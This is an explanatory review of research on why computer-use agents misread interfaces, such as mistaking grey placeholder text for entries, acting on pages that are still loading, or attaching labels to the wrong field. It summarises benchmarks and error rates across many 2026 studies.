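*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could set a control to an exact state, such as moving a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 2,209 tasks with 23 kinds of control on computers, phones and the web. The agent sees a single static screenshot and gives two points, one for where the control is and one for where to operate it. UGround-7B, an open model for locating interface elements, had the best average results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the three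 closed models.

| What Ji and colleagues measured | UGround-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The first point is on the control | 53.0% | 36.4% |
| The second point is on the part that changes the state | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| The first point matches the control's place after the change, and the control reaches the exact state | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| The second point matches the part to operate after the change, and the control reaches the exact state | 22.8% | 10.0% |

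The last row shows the main score. UGround-7B's best main score was 32.8%, for web pages. The other models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current models.

The benchmark reveals little about whether agents can read a state, because its default prompt gives the current state along with the target, for example that the slider is at 45.2%. Most of the errors are grounding errors, usually clicks that miss the part of the control that changes the state. Ji and colleagues confirmed this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash extra help. On phones, a written description of the control, including its visible state, raised the main score only from 17.6% to 17.9%, while a box marking where to click raised it to 26.1%.

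The results for individual controls fit this explanation. UGround-7B found 82.1% of sliders but hit the right spot on none of them, while on tabs, which are larger and need only a click, it hit the right spot 80% of the time. However, this breakdown probably covers only part of the data, because the scores for switches are all multiples of 1/39 although the benchmark contains 129 switches. All eight models in the breakdown also scored zero on seven kinds of control, including dropdown menus and date pickers, even at finding them. Some of these zeros may stand for controls that were missing from that part of the data.

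### Pages that are still loading

After the user enters a postcode, the delivery form might take a few seconds to fetch the time slots. Meanwhile it shows a spinner or grey blocks where the slots will appear. A person waits for the slots to load, but an agent that mistakes the page for complete may report that there are no deliveries that day, or click where a slot is about to appear and choose the wrong one.

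Jin and colleagues show an agent that began its task while the content was still loading, despite a spinner in the middle of the screen. This was a visual error, because the spinner was in the screenshot. In other cases, the agent has no chance to see that the interface isn't ready. Shao and colleagues found that Bytebot, which runs a virtual computer, opened Firefox without checking whether it had loaded. Another program, cua, reported that a key press had succeeded before the screen had finished changing, so the next screenshot still showed the old state.

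Agents also make the opposite mistake and treat a slow page as a broken one. *GUITester* (2026), a study of agents that look for software faults, reports that the agents occasionally listed a page as defective because it took six or seven seconds to load.

Taking a screenshot can change an element's state. In a program called computer_use_ootb, taking a screenshot closed a dropdown menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent saw the closed menu, reopened it and took another screenshot, which closed it again. Shao and colleagues describe this as an endless cycle that the program could not detect. The agent correctly saw each time that the menu was closed, but it had no way to learn why.

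### Labels that belong to a neighbouring field

A form shows which field a label describes by the label's position rather than its wording. On the delivery form, "Postcode" might sit halfway between the City field above it and the Postcode field below. If every other label is above its field, a person will infer that this one is too. An agent that reads the label correctly but attaches it to the field above will type the correct postcode into the City field.

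Tables and grids depend on position even more. In one of Jin and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to choose a calendar time slot by finding the cell where the "8pm" row met the "Sunday, May 5th" column. In another, several apps had the same name, and the agent could identify the right one only from the instruction to use the icon in the fourth row and fourth column.

In *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on matching information to form fields. They built 25 web forms, including job applications and insurance claims, and supplied documents or descriptions containing the answers, with 13,800 values in all. The model had to give all its clicks and typing for each page at once, so it could not see the result and correct a mistake.

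The models usually gave the right values but rarely clicked the right elements. For short text fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 98.7% of the values correctly, but only 0.9% of its clicks were on the right element. Across complete forms, no model scored above 1.1% for clicks, while the best score for values was 72.7%. Li and colleagues scored values generously, counting a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if the model put it in the wrong field.

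Most of the wrong clicks probably happened because the models aimed poorly, not because they matched labels with the wrong field. Several models did better on large description boxes, where up to 11.1% of clicks were correct, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger target. Adding rulers along the edges of the screenshot also improved click accuracy somewhat, mainly on simple forms.

*MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about phone screenshots, so they did not have to aim a click. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 93.2% of the questions about elements' relative positions and 85.0% of those about what elements were for. In Japanese, its score on relative position was only 62.3%. Choosing from four answers is easier than working out a crowded form unaided, but the English result suggests that the model's near-zero click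 scores on forms were not mainly due to confusion about layout.

There seem to be no published results for current models on the *FormFactory* forms. To measure label errors directly, a new test would have to record which field the model was targeting as well as where it clicked.

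## Why faint text and layout conventions mislead models

An agent could mistake the grey placeholder "London" for an entry for several reasons. The screenshot may not show whether the word is a placeholder or an entry. The shades may differ, but too slightly for the difference to reach the model intact. The model may detect the grey but not connect it with placeholder text. Or "London" may be so likely in that field that the model treats it as an entry whatever its shade. The cause matters because a better model cannot recover information missing from the screenshot, and sharpening the image does little if the model hasn't learned what grey text means in a form.

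Researchers have tested some of these explanations on related problems, including small text, button states and menu commands in unusual places.

### When the screenshot cannot settle the question

Jin and colleagues describe the agent's position with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The software is in a hidden state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o*, which here is the screenshot, and it also has the user's task *u* and a history *h* of earlier screenshots and actions. It can base its decision only on these:

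information state = (o, u, h)

A program that can also read the DOM has a fuller, "privileged" state. Two privileged states can produce the same information state for the agent, which must then behave the same way in both. If the best actions in those two states differ, this is called perceptual aliasing, and the agent will do worse on average than a program with the fuller state. This happens, for example, when a screenshot fails to catch a blinking cursor.

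Suppose an agent is told to fill in the empty fields on the delivery form and leave the others alone. The user's profile gives the city as Leeds, and the City field shows "London" in grey. On most sites this would be a placeholder, but a designer can easily make a real value grey too.

| True state | What the screenshot shows | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| "London" is a placeholder and the value is empty | "London" in grey | Type "Leeds" |
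| "London" is a prefilled value that the designer coloured grey | "London" in grey | Leave the field alone |

If 70% of such fields hold placeholders, an agent that sees only this screenshot does best by typing "Leeds" every time, and it will be right 70% of the time. Improving the model's vision would not raise that rate, but an agent that checked the field's value in the DOM would always be right.

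Jin and colleagues therefore call an agent's chosen action a hallucination only if its expected value is more than a tolerance, δ, below that of the best action available on the same information. In the example, typing has an expected value of 0.7 and leaving the field alone has 0.3. An agent that leaves it alone loses 0.4 in expected value, so it is hallucinating if δ is below 0.4. An agent that types "Leeds" is not hallucinating, even when it overwrites a real entry. Nobody can compute the best policy for real software, so human experts who see only what the agent sees stand in for it.

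Whether two screens are aliased depends on the task as well as the pixels. If the user's city is London and the harness clears the field before typing, then typing "London" is right whether the field is empty or already filled, so the identical appearance does no harm. History also matters. When someone clicks to the right of the text, browsers normally put the cursor at the start of an empty field but at the end of a filled one, so a screenshot taken after the click can distinguish two fields that looked the same before it.

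Aliasing happens whenever a site gives placeholder hints and entered values the same style, because a screenshot then doesn't show which one a field contains. How often this happens is unknown. Default browser colours make the two look different in a full-size screenshot, and an agent that confuses them there has made an avoidable mistake. But the model may receive a much smaller image than the one on the monitor, and the difference may not be visible in it.

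### How much of the grey reaches the model

Web designers measure how well text stands out with the contrast ratio, which W3C defines in its accessibility guidelines:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A computer stores a neutral grey as a number *v* between 0 and 255. For all but the darkest greys, the luminance is:

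L = ((v ÷ 255 + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4

By default, Chrome and Firefox show placeholders on a white page in a grey of about v = 117, which has a luminance of 0.178. Its contrast with white is 1.05 ÷ 0.228, or about 4.6 to 1, compared with 1.05 ÷ 0.05, or 21 to 1, for black text. An agent checking whether a field is filled in also has to distinguish the grey from typed text, so the contrast between those two matters as well.

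| Text colour | Contrast with a white page | Contrast with black typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Black (v = 0) | 21 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Common placeholder grey (v = 117) | 4.6 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Paler grey (v = 169) | 2.4 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |

For any grey, the contrast with white multiplied by the contrast with black is 21, so a designer who darkens a hint to make it more readable also makes it look more like an entry. W3C's guidelines call for a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 for text of ordinary size, which the common placeholder grey just meets and the paler one does not. Many sites also show typed text in dark grey instead of black. If that grey is v = 51, its contrast with the common placeholder grey is only 2.7 to 1.

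These ratios apply to solid areas of colour, but letters consist of thin strokes. When Anthropic's sample code shrinks a screenshot from a 2560 by 1440 monitor to 0.56 of its size, a vertical stroke that was one pixel wide covers only 56% of a pixel, and the white page fills the rest. If the resizing program simply averages the colours, the shades change like this:

| One-pixel stroke on white | Full size | Scale 0.88 | Scale 0.56, stroke inside one pixel | Scale 0.56, stroke split over two pixels |
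|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black typed text | 0 | 31 | 112 | 184 |
| Placeholder grey | 117 | 134 | 178 | 216 |

At a scale of 0.56, the black stroke has a pixel value of 112, close to the placeholder's shade at full size. A black stroke split over two pixels is even paler than a grey stroke that falls inside one, so a single pixel is no longer enough to tell black text from grey. Whole words can still be told apart because, averaged over all its strokes, the black word remains almost twice as dark as the grey one. Smoothed fonts and better resizing methods change these numbers, but they cannot restore detail that the smaller image has too few pixels to hold.

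Some services shrink images further. Jahin and Parvez (2026) found in *GUI-PRIMITIVES* that OpenAI's service silently reduced large screenshots to about 1024 pixels on the longer side for the models they tested. This scales a screenshot from the same monitor by a factor of 0.4.

The model then cuts the image into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers. At a scale of 0.56, "London" in ordinary type is about 30 pixels wide, so it spans two or three patches, each of which also contains some white page and perhaps part of the field's border. This step need not lose anything, because the list of numbers can be long enough to preserve every pixel. But the model may not learn to keep track of a word's shade if its training tasks reward reading the word and rarely depend on its colour. This plausibly explains the error, but nobody has measured it for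 placeholders. The Wordle agent could name colours in simple grids but misread them during play, which suggests that a model can receive colour information without using it.

In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of image size. They showed eight Qwen models pairs of consecutive screenshots from recorded web sessions and asked whether the user had clicked, typed or selected something in between. For typing and selecting, the model also had to give the exact text. All eight models improved when the researchers raised the limit on the images' longer side from 512 to 1024 pixels, with Qwen3.5-27B going from 54.8% to 62.6%. Larger images did not reliably help the models choose which of two screens came next, so the gain probably came from reading small text. The experiment cannot show whether shades also became easier to distinguish.

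Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faint text more directly in *RealGUINoise*. They altered websites and phone apps in 42 ways and compared how seven agents performed with and without each change. One change put a page's text in a low-contrast colour, and another made the text smaller. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and the seventh used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried each task three times and passed if it succeeded at least once.

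| Kind of change | Example | Relative fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A page that takes very long to load | 35.3% |
| Meaning | Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behaviour | A menu that opens only when the pointer is over it | 23.1% |
| Appearance | Low-contrast text | 16.0% |

Changes to appearance reduced success the least. One of them, which blurred the page and removed its colour, had almost no effect. The screenshot-only agents were also fairly robust. Claude's computer use agent lost 6.6% of its successes under these changes, while Browser-Use, which used both screenshots and DOM information, lost 41.4%. If a weak visual signal were the main problem, the agents that relied entirely on screenshots should have lost the most. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because the agents also differ in how they plan and act.

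The result is a poor guide to how agents handle suggestion text for two reasons. First, the 16.0% is an average that also covers cookie banners, pop-ups and embedded frames, some of which hide the whole page. Second, turning all the text on a page pale makes it harder to read, but an agent could read every word and finish its task while still being unable to tell suggestion text from text that has been entered. Most of the websites in the test were search engines, news sites and shops, where finding the right words is often enough to complete the task.

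Changes to a page's appearance had a large effect on the agents' routes. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the route on the clean page into the route on the altered one, then divided by the length of the clean route. The average for appearance changes was 1.15, the highest of the four categories. Some of these detours may come from misreadings that the agent later corrected. Others were unavoidable, since closing a pop-up takes an extra click. Routes can also differ between two runs on the same clean page.

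### Reading the words but not the styling

A model could receive a clear image of the grey "London" and not know that grey means "not entered yet". Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, using 3,483 questions about 292 applications. They marked the relevant part of the screenshot, often with a red box, and gave the model a short list of answers, so it did not have to find the element or aim a click. Some questions were about an element's state, such as whether a button was enabled or a switch was on. Others were about what an element does or what its position means.

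| Model | State | Function | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.0% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.3% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.5% | 59.5% | 59.4% |

Eleven of the twelve models did worst on questions about state. For o3, the state and function scores differ by only about one point, which could easily be chance, since the percentages imply there were about 218 state questions. For the other models in the table, the difference is between five and ten points. All of them date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

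When a model gives a wrong answer about a field's state, it may have failed to detect the styling or failed to interpret it. The red box doesn't help with either problem. To tell which one occurred, a researcher would have to ask the model both what colour the field's text is and whether anyone has filled the field in.

Sometimes a model knows a convention but applies it where it does not hold. In one question, a notice about new features appeared in front of a page of favourites in Safari, and the model had to decide whether the notice prevented the user from clicking on the favourites. It did not, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered that it did. Gemini reasoned that, under standard interface design, a window of this kind disables whatever is behind it. Teaching a model that "grey means a hint" could cause a similar error, since the model would then mistake the greyed-out "United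 Kingdom" in the delivery form's Country field for a hint when it is a real value.

In another question, a search page shows "Japan" next to a switch that restricts results to one region, but the switch is off. Much like the grey "London" suggestion, the word is on the screen but has no effect. A model that relies only on the word will incorrectly answer that the results are restricted to Japan.

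Shi and colleagues turned this and similar questions into 39 practical tasks. In the task for this question, the model had to turn on the restriction with a single click. Models that had answered a question wrongly always failed the matching task, which the researchers take as evidence that the knowledge is necessary. But the models also failed most tasks after answering correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, completing 20% of those tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed none. When success is so rare, failure after a wrong answer is weak evidence that the missing knowledge caused it.

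The models also lacked some knowledge of how interfaces respond. Shown a screenshot with a marked action and asked to choose the resulting screen, o3 was right 74.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 49.8% of the time. Many models confused single clicks, double clicks and right clicks. Knowing that typing replaces a placeholder or that Tab accepts an inline suggestion is the same kind of knowledge, but the published scores have no separate category for either.

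Training a model to operate software does not necessarily teach it these conventions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B further trained to operate software, yet it scored lower than the original on both state (49.5% vs. 53.2%) and function (59.5% vs. 67.8%). Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model worse at following quiz instructions, so lost knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

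Models seem to use more than the words on a screen. When Jahin and Parvez heavily blurred screenshots before asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to click on elements, its accuracy fell only from 22.0% to 16.7%. They infer that the model relied more on overall layout than on fine text. But blurring leaves the position and size of large elements roughly intact, so a model that depends on layout could still overlook the shade of a word.

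### When the model expects a certain answer

A model has seen many forms, and it usually has the user's instructions. If the user has just mentioned London and the City field shows "London", the model may conclude that the field is already filled in without considering the shade of the text. To test how far a model can get on expectation alone, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B three tasks with the normal screenshots, with black rectangles in their place, and with only some background details, such as the type of website.

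| Task | Normal images | Black images | Background details only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled screenshots in order | 28.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Name the action between two screenshots | 57.5% | 43.1% | 42.1% | 33.3% |
| Choose which of two screens came next | 70.8% | 49.1% | 49.6% | 49.9% |

Without screenshots, the model did no better than guessing on the first and last tasks, so it had been using them. It still named the action correctly more than 40% of the time, but that doesn't require subtle knowledge of websites. Clicks made up 461 of the 1,000 actions, so a program that always answered "click" would have scored 46.1%, more than the model scored without screenshots.

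The preference for clicks seems to persist when the images are included. In the main test, the same model recognised 88.9% of the clicks but only 43.8% of the typing. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, recognised 69.6% of the typing. A model that cannot tell when someone has just typed into a page could not reliably judge whether a user filled in a field. However, these images were at most 512 pixels on the longer side, so some of the new text may have been too small to see.

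A faint hint also differs from a black image because the grey "London" provides some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining expectation with evidence, shows how this might affect the agent's reading. Suppose the rest of the form is complete, so the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the City field is full too. If a sharp image favours "placeholder" by 100 to 1, the odds become 9 to 100, and the chance that the field is full drops to about 8%. If shrinking the image has weakened that evidence to 4 to 1, the odds become 9 to 4, and the chance is 69%. Models don't necessarily reason this way, but the example shows how an expectation that is harmless with a sharp image could determine the agent's answer when the image is poor.

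The best evidence that expectations can override what is on the screen comes from everyday use. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people a GPT-5-based agent that worked with their screen readers. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models and examined what each agent had seen and done.

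GPT-5 failed to complete 597 of the commands. In 102 of these failures (17.1%), it followed a procedure it had learned instead of the interface in front of it. For example, some commands that worked in Word failed in OneNote because the agent used the same steps. When asked to insert a comment in Word, it looked under the Review tab, where Microsoft's instructions place the command, although it was also available under Home.

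In another 68 cases, or 11.4%, the agent chose a common option despite the user's instructions. When a participant asked for custom margins in Word, it sometimes selected "Normal" or "Narrow" instead of opening the dialog where it could enter the measurements. Similarly, an agent may accept a plausible value in a field without checking whether it is the one the user asked for.

The four other models relied on learned procedures less often, in 233 of 2,892 incomplete attempts, or about 8%. GPT-5 completed the most commands and also followed procedures from memory most often. A stronger model may have learned more procedures and may rely on them more. However, GPT-5 ran on the participants' own computers and the other models ran in fresh copies of the applications, which could account for part of the difference.

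Every model received a structured description of the interface as well as the screenshot, so the correct information was often available in text and the errors were not purely visual. This strengthens the case that expectation can override good evidence, but it also makes the errors weak evidence about faint text. Kodandaram and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the records of each run. They did not test this explanation experimentally, which would require changing what a model expected while keeping the screen the same.

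### How to test for one cause at a time

Jahin and Parvez test a single visual skill in isolation, using 497 pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same screenshot, but one might ask for the button to the left of "Save" and the other for the button to the right. A model that always clicks on the most prominent button will get one right and the other wrong, so the habit gives it no advantage. In 253 pairs, other parts of the wording also differ, but not in a way that favours either answer.

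None of the 19 models got more than 32% of the items right, mostly because they failed to find the elements. Between 60% and 92% of their clicks missed both buttons. When a click did land on one of the two, it was the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and position in a list. For "inside" versus "outside" and "visible" versus "hidden", the models did no better than chance. Marking the two possible answers raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%.

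A test of placeholder text could follow the same plan, but each pair would use the same question and change the field. Both screenshots would show "London" in a marked City field, as a placeholder in one and as entered text in the other, and the model would have to say whether the field was empty. A model that always answered "full" would score 50%. The researcher could then vary one condition at a time to separate the possible causes.

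| Possible cause | Evidence so far | What the test would show |
|---|---|---|
| The screenshot does not settle the question | A mathematical argument shows that this can happen, but nobody has counted the cases | People who see the same image do no better than the model |
| The difference in shade is too weak | Experiments show that larger images help models recover text, but they did not test shade separately | Errors fall as the image gets larger or the shades move further apart |
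| The model does not know the convention | Models score lower on states than on functions, but the tests do not separate seeing from knowing | The model names the colour correctly and still says that the field is full |
| Expectation overrides the screen | Records show agents following learned procedures, but nobody has varied the expectation alone | Errors rise when the instructions mention London and fall when they mention Leeds |

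All four explanations remain conjecture for suggestion text. A test would be easy to build, because a program can generate thousands of forms with known true values. Jahin and Parvez generated 704 of their 994 items this way. They took the other 290 from real desktop screenshots, where 96.2% of clicks missed both candidates, so a model that does well on simple generated forms might still misread a crowded real one.

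## How often agents misread the screen

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found misreadings in 73.1% of the desktop tasks given to one agent. Jin and colleagues found errors of some kind in roughly 39% to 58% of the responses of three other models. What each figure measures depends on how the researchers labelled failures and what total they divided by, and neither is the chance that an agent will mistake the grey "London" for an entry.

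### Labelling a failure as a misreading

If an agent submits the delivery form without a city, a researcher has to look for the cause in the record of the run. An agent that wrote "the city is already filled in" probably mistook the grey hint for an entry. If it wrote nothing about the field and went straight to the postcode, it may have misread the hint or forgotten the field.

Choi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had misread the screen. They instructed it to label a failure as a misreading only if there was evidence that the agent's belief about the screen differed from what the screen showed. It could label a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning named the right target.

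The judge labels only tasks that failed in full or in part, so it does not count harmless misreadings, such as when an agent mistakes the grey "London" for an entry but types "Leeds" over it. It also does not count misreadings that leave no trace in the agent's reasoning or actions.

### Four kinds of failure

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three benchmarks. They used 316 OSWorld tasks, set in ordinary desktop programs and limited to 50 steps each, and 50 randomly chosen web tasks from WebForge. The third benchmark, AgentNetBench, shows the model screenshots from recorded sessions and compares each action it proposes with the recorded one.

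| Category | What goes wrong | Share of OSWorld tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the task, the next step or whether it has finished | 82.6% | 261 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | The agent misreads the visible screen | 73.1% | 231 |
| Hidden operation blindness | The agent does not find a menu, shortcut or other control that is out of sight | 67.1% | 212 |
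| Grounding error | The agent chooses the right target but misses it | 27.5% | 87 |

The task counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. The judge is instructed to divide by all tasks, including those the agent completed, and each of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 316.

Misreading was therefore even more common among the failures. Since 261 tasks have the cognitive failure label, at least that many failed in full or in part. If the total was close to 261, the judge found a misreading in almost nine out of ten failed tasks.

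The shares add up to 250% because a task can have several labels. With about 261 failures, the average failed task had three of the four labels. The labels are supposed to be root causes, but they overlap so much that 73.1% cannot be the share of tasks that failed *because* of a misreading. An agent might misread a menu early in a run, recover, and fail much later for another reason.

Choi and colleagues call hidden operation blindness the dominant failure on OSWorld, although it was only the third most common. In their conclusion they add cognitive failure but still leave out misreading, which was the second most common.

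On AgentNetBench, misreading was the most common failure, at 45.1%. This is a share of single actions, so it isn't comparable with the OSWorld figure. An agent has up to 50 chances to misread something during a task. If it misread 2.6% of screens, and the errors were independent, about 73% of its 50-step runs would contain a misreading. On WebForge, the agent completed one of the 50 tasks, and the most common label was grounding error, at 70.0%.

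The broad misreading category covers believing that a dialog is open when it isn't, mistaking which object is selected, and wrongly inferring that a form has already changed. It would include taking a placeholder for an entry, but the figures do not show how many agents did this. Choi and colleagues also do not report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

GPT-5.4-mini was a weak agent, with an average OSWorld score of 18.3%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers an updated version of the benchmark, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent at 90.2%. If an agent fails 14% of its tasks, at most 14% of its tasks can have the misreading label, so the 73.1% figure does not apply to current models.

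### Eight kinds of hallucination

Jin and colleagues count errors of perception and errors of reasoning as hallucinations, and divide each group into four types:

| Type | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot state | Perception | The agent starts work on a page that is still loading |
| Element existence | Perception | The agent clicks a "back" arrow that isn't there |
| Element attribute | Perception | The agent clicks a control that needs a long press |
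| Element relation | Perception | The agent picks the wrong cell in a calendar |
| Instruction | Reasoning | The agent opens the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Context | Reasoning | The agent's action does not match its own reasoning |
| Logic | Reasoning | The agent decides to go back in order to see meeting details, though going back would not show them |
| Fact | Reasoning | The agent takes Parinacota, in Chile, for Paris |

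The researchers also used language models as judges, but tested them first. They labelled a set of agents' responses by hand, accepting up to three types for each, and then had seven models label the same responses. Some responses were sound but differed from the recorded answer, such as tapping an on-screen back arrow instead of using the phone's own back command. A judge that only compared each response with the recorded answer would mislabel these.

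| Judge | Named an accepted type | Correctly said whether there was a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 89.8% |
| Seed-1.8 | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 60.0% | 76.0% |

The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a judge that flagged every response as containing a hallucination would have been right about 67% of the time. Gemini's published error rates imply that about two thirds of the responses contained one.

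The scores also depended on who had labelled the responses. On the yes-or-no question, Seed-1.8 agreed with one researcher 84.0% of the time and with another only 62.4%, while Gemini stayed close to 90% with both. When several judges kept disagreeing with a label, the researchers reviewed it and could accept the judges' answer if they all found it reasonable. This may have corrected mistakes, but it also raised the judges' scores.

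The three judges then assessed three open models with seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The table shows how often each judge found a hallucination:

| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 39.0% | 41.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 38.5% | 40.2% |

Jin and colleagues deliberately chose "error-prone queries", so these frequencies don't reflect everyday use. An agent that goes wrong on half of these queries may do much better on ordinary screens.

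The choice of judge also matters. GUI-Owl's rate ranges from 39.0% to 54.5% for the same responses. Gemini caught 94.3% of the hallucinations in the hand-labelled set, but its error rates imply that it also flagged about 19.5% of the sound responses. If it was equally accurate here, its figures can be corrected like this:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.195) ÷ (0.943 − 0.195)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gives 0.380 ÷ 0.748, or about 51%. GUI-Owl's rate falls to about 47% and UI-TARS's to 29%.

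Some of the remaining errors are not misreadings. UI-TARS was particularly prone to ignoring instructions, which is a reasoning error. Most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception errors were of the "element relation" type, which includes grounding errors where the click lands on empty space beside the right button. The judges named only the first hallucination they found and checked perception before reasoning, so the breakdown may understate reasoning errors.

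### Recognising what changed

An agent partway through a form can compare the current screen with earlier ones. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can make such comparisons, using 2,013 questions based on recordings of people doing office work in about 15 applications on Linux.

In 1,550 of these, the model gets one screenshot from just before an action and one from just after it. It must identify whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, entered text or pressed a command key, and give details such as the exact text. Pillai and colleagues score each kind of action with F1, which combines what share of those actions the model finds with how often it is right when it names one. A perfect score is 1. They average the five scores so that clicks, 71% of the actions, don't dominate the result. A model that always answered "click" would average 0.17.

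| Model | Average F1 | F1 for text entry | Exact text | Exact key command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.80 | 0.93 | 81.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 84.4% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.95 | 66.7% | 33.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.48 | 0.58 | 43.0% | 9.8% |

The stronger models usually notice when someone has typed something. This should help an agent that saw the text in the City field change from grey to dark. It helps less when an agent opens a form that somebody else has already worked on, because the agent has no earlier screenshot for comparison.

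The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Reviewers removed any pair of screenshots that more than one action could explain. Typing "London" and pressing Tab to accept the suggestion "Londonderry" looks the same afterwards as typing the whole name, so reviewers would probably have removed a pair like that. Pillai and colleagues point out that different states can look almost identical. A saved document and an unsaved one, for example, may differ by a single character in the title bar.

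In the other 463 questions, the model has to put three screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to pick it out without being told whether there is one. When all three came from the same recording, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ordered them correctly 65.1% of the time. Guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time, or 16.7% if the model were told that all three came from the same recording.

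Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at finding the stray screenshot, identifying it in 97.1% of cases, but it got the whole answer right in only 51.4% of those cases. Telling whether a screenshot belongs to the task is evidently easier than telling when it was taken. An agent that confuses the order could mistake an old screenshot of the empty City field for the current one and fill in the field again.

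### Errors on rarely visited screens

An average over many steps can hide an error that happens on only a few screens. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, studied eight agents on three phone apps and three websites. They grouped screens by what the user can do there, whatever the screens look like, and calculated a success rate for each group:

success rate of a group = successful steps there ÷ all steps there

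In the three apps and sites for which Zhang and colleagues give a breakdown, the least visited quarter of the groups accounted for 4.16% of steps on average. An agent could fail all of those steps and still score almost 96%. If one of those steps is the last check before an order goes out, the average score will barely show that the agent misreads it. Zhang and colleagues measured how rare the screens were, but not how much damage an error on them would do.

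They also found that 60.4% of failures fell in 20% of the groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1% to 76.2%. This suggests that agents have particular weak spots, but failures are concentrated partly because agents take more steps in some groups than in others. The busiest quarter of the groups accounted for 51.6% of steps, so it would contain about half of the failures even if every screen were equally difficult. The automatic version of the method also found only 7 to 17 groups per app or site, so 20% may mean just one or two groups.

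Zhang and colleagues do not separate misreadings from other failures. But a researcher could use their method to study placeholder text by grouping all the screens that show it and calculating the success rate for those alone.

### Where agents stand on long tasks

The best agents now complete most short desktop tasks, so researchers have moved on to longer ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a set of untidy receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. In June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%.

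Scores have since risen a long way. The table combines the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page with company results collected by Steel.dev:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Another entry there with the same settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
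| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, on the offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google's own run, on the offline tasks only |

The conditions differ too much for a ranking. Snorkel AI does not explain the gap between its two entries for Claude Opus 5, and neither site lists a score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents have also become faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%, took about 75.

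The agents that Yuan and colleagues tested in June lost track of the user's conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They did worst when they had to work out something that was not shown on the screen. The researchers do not think basic control of the interface was the main problem.

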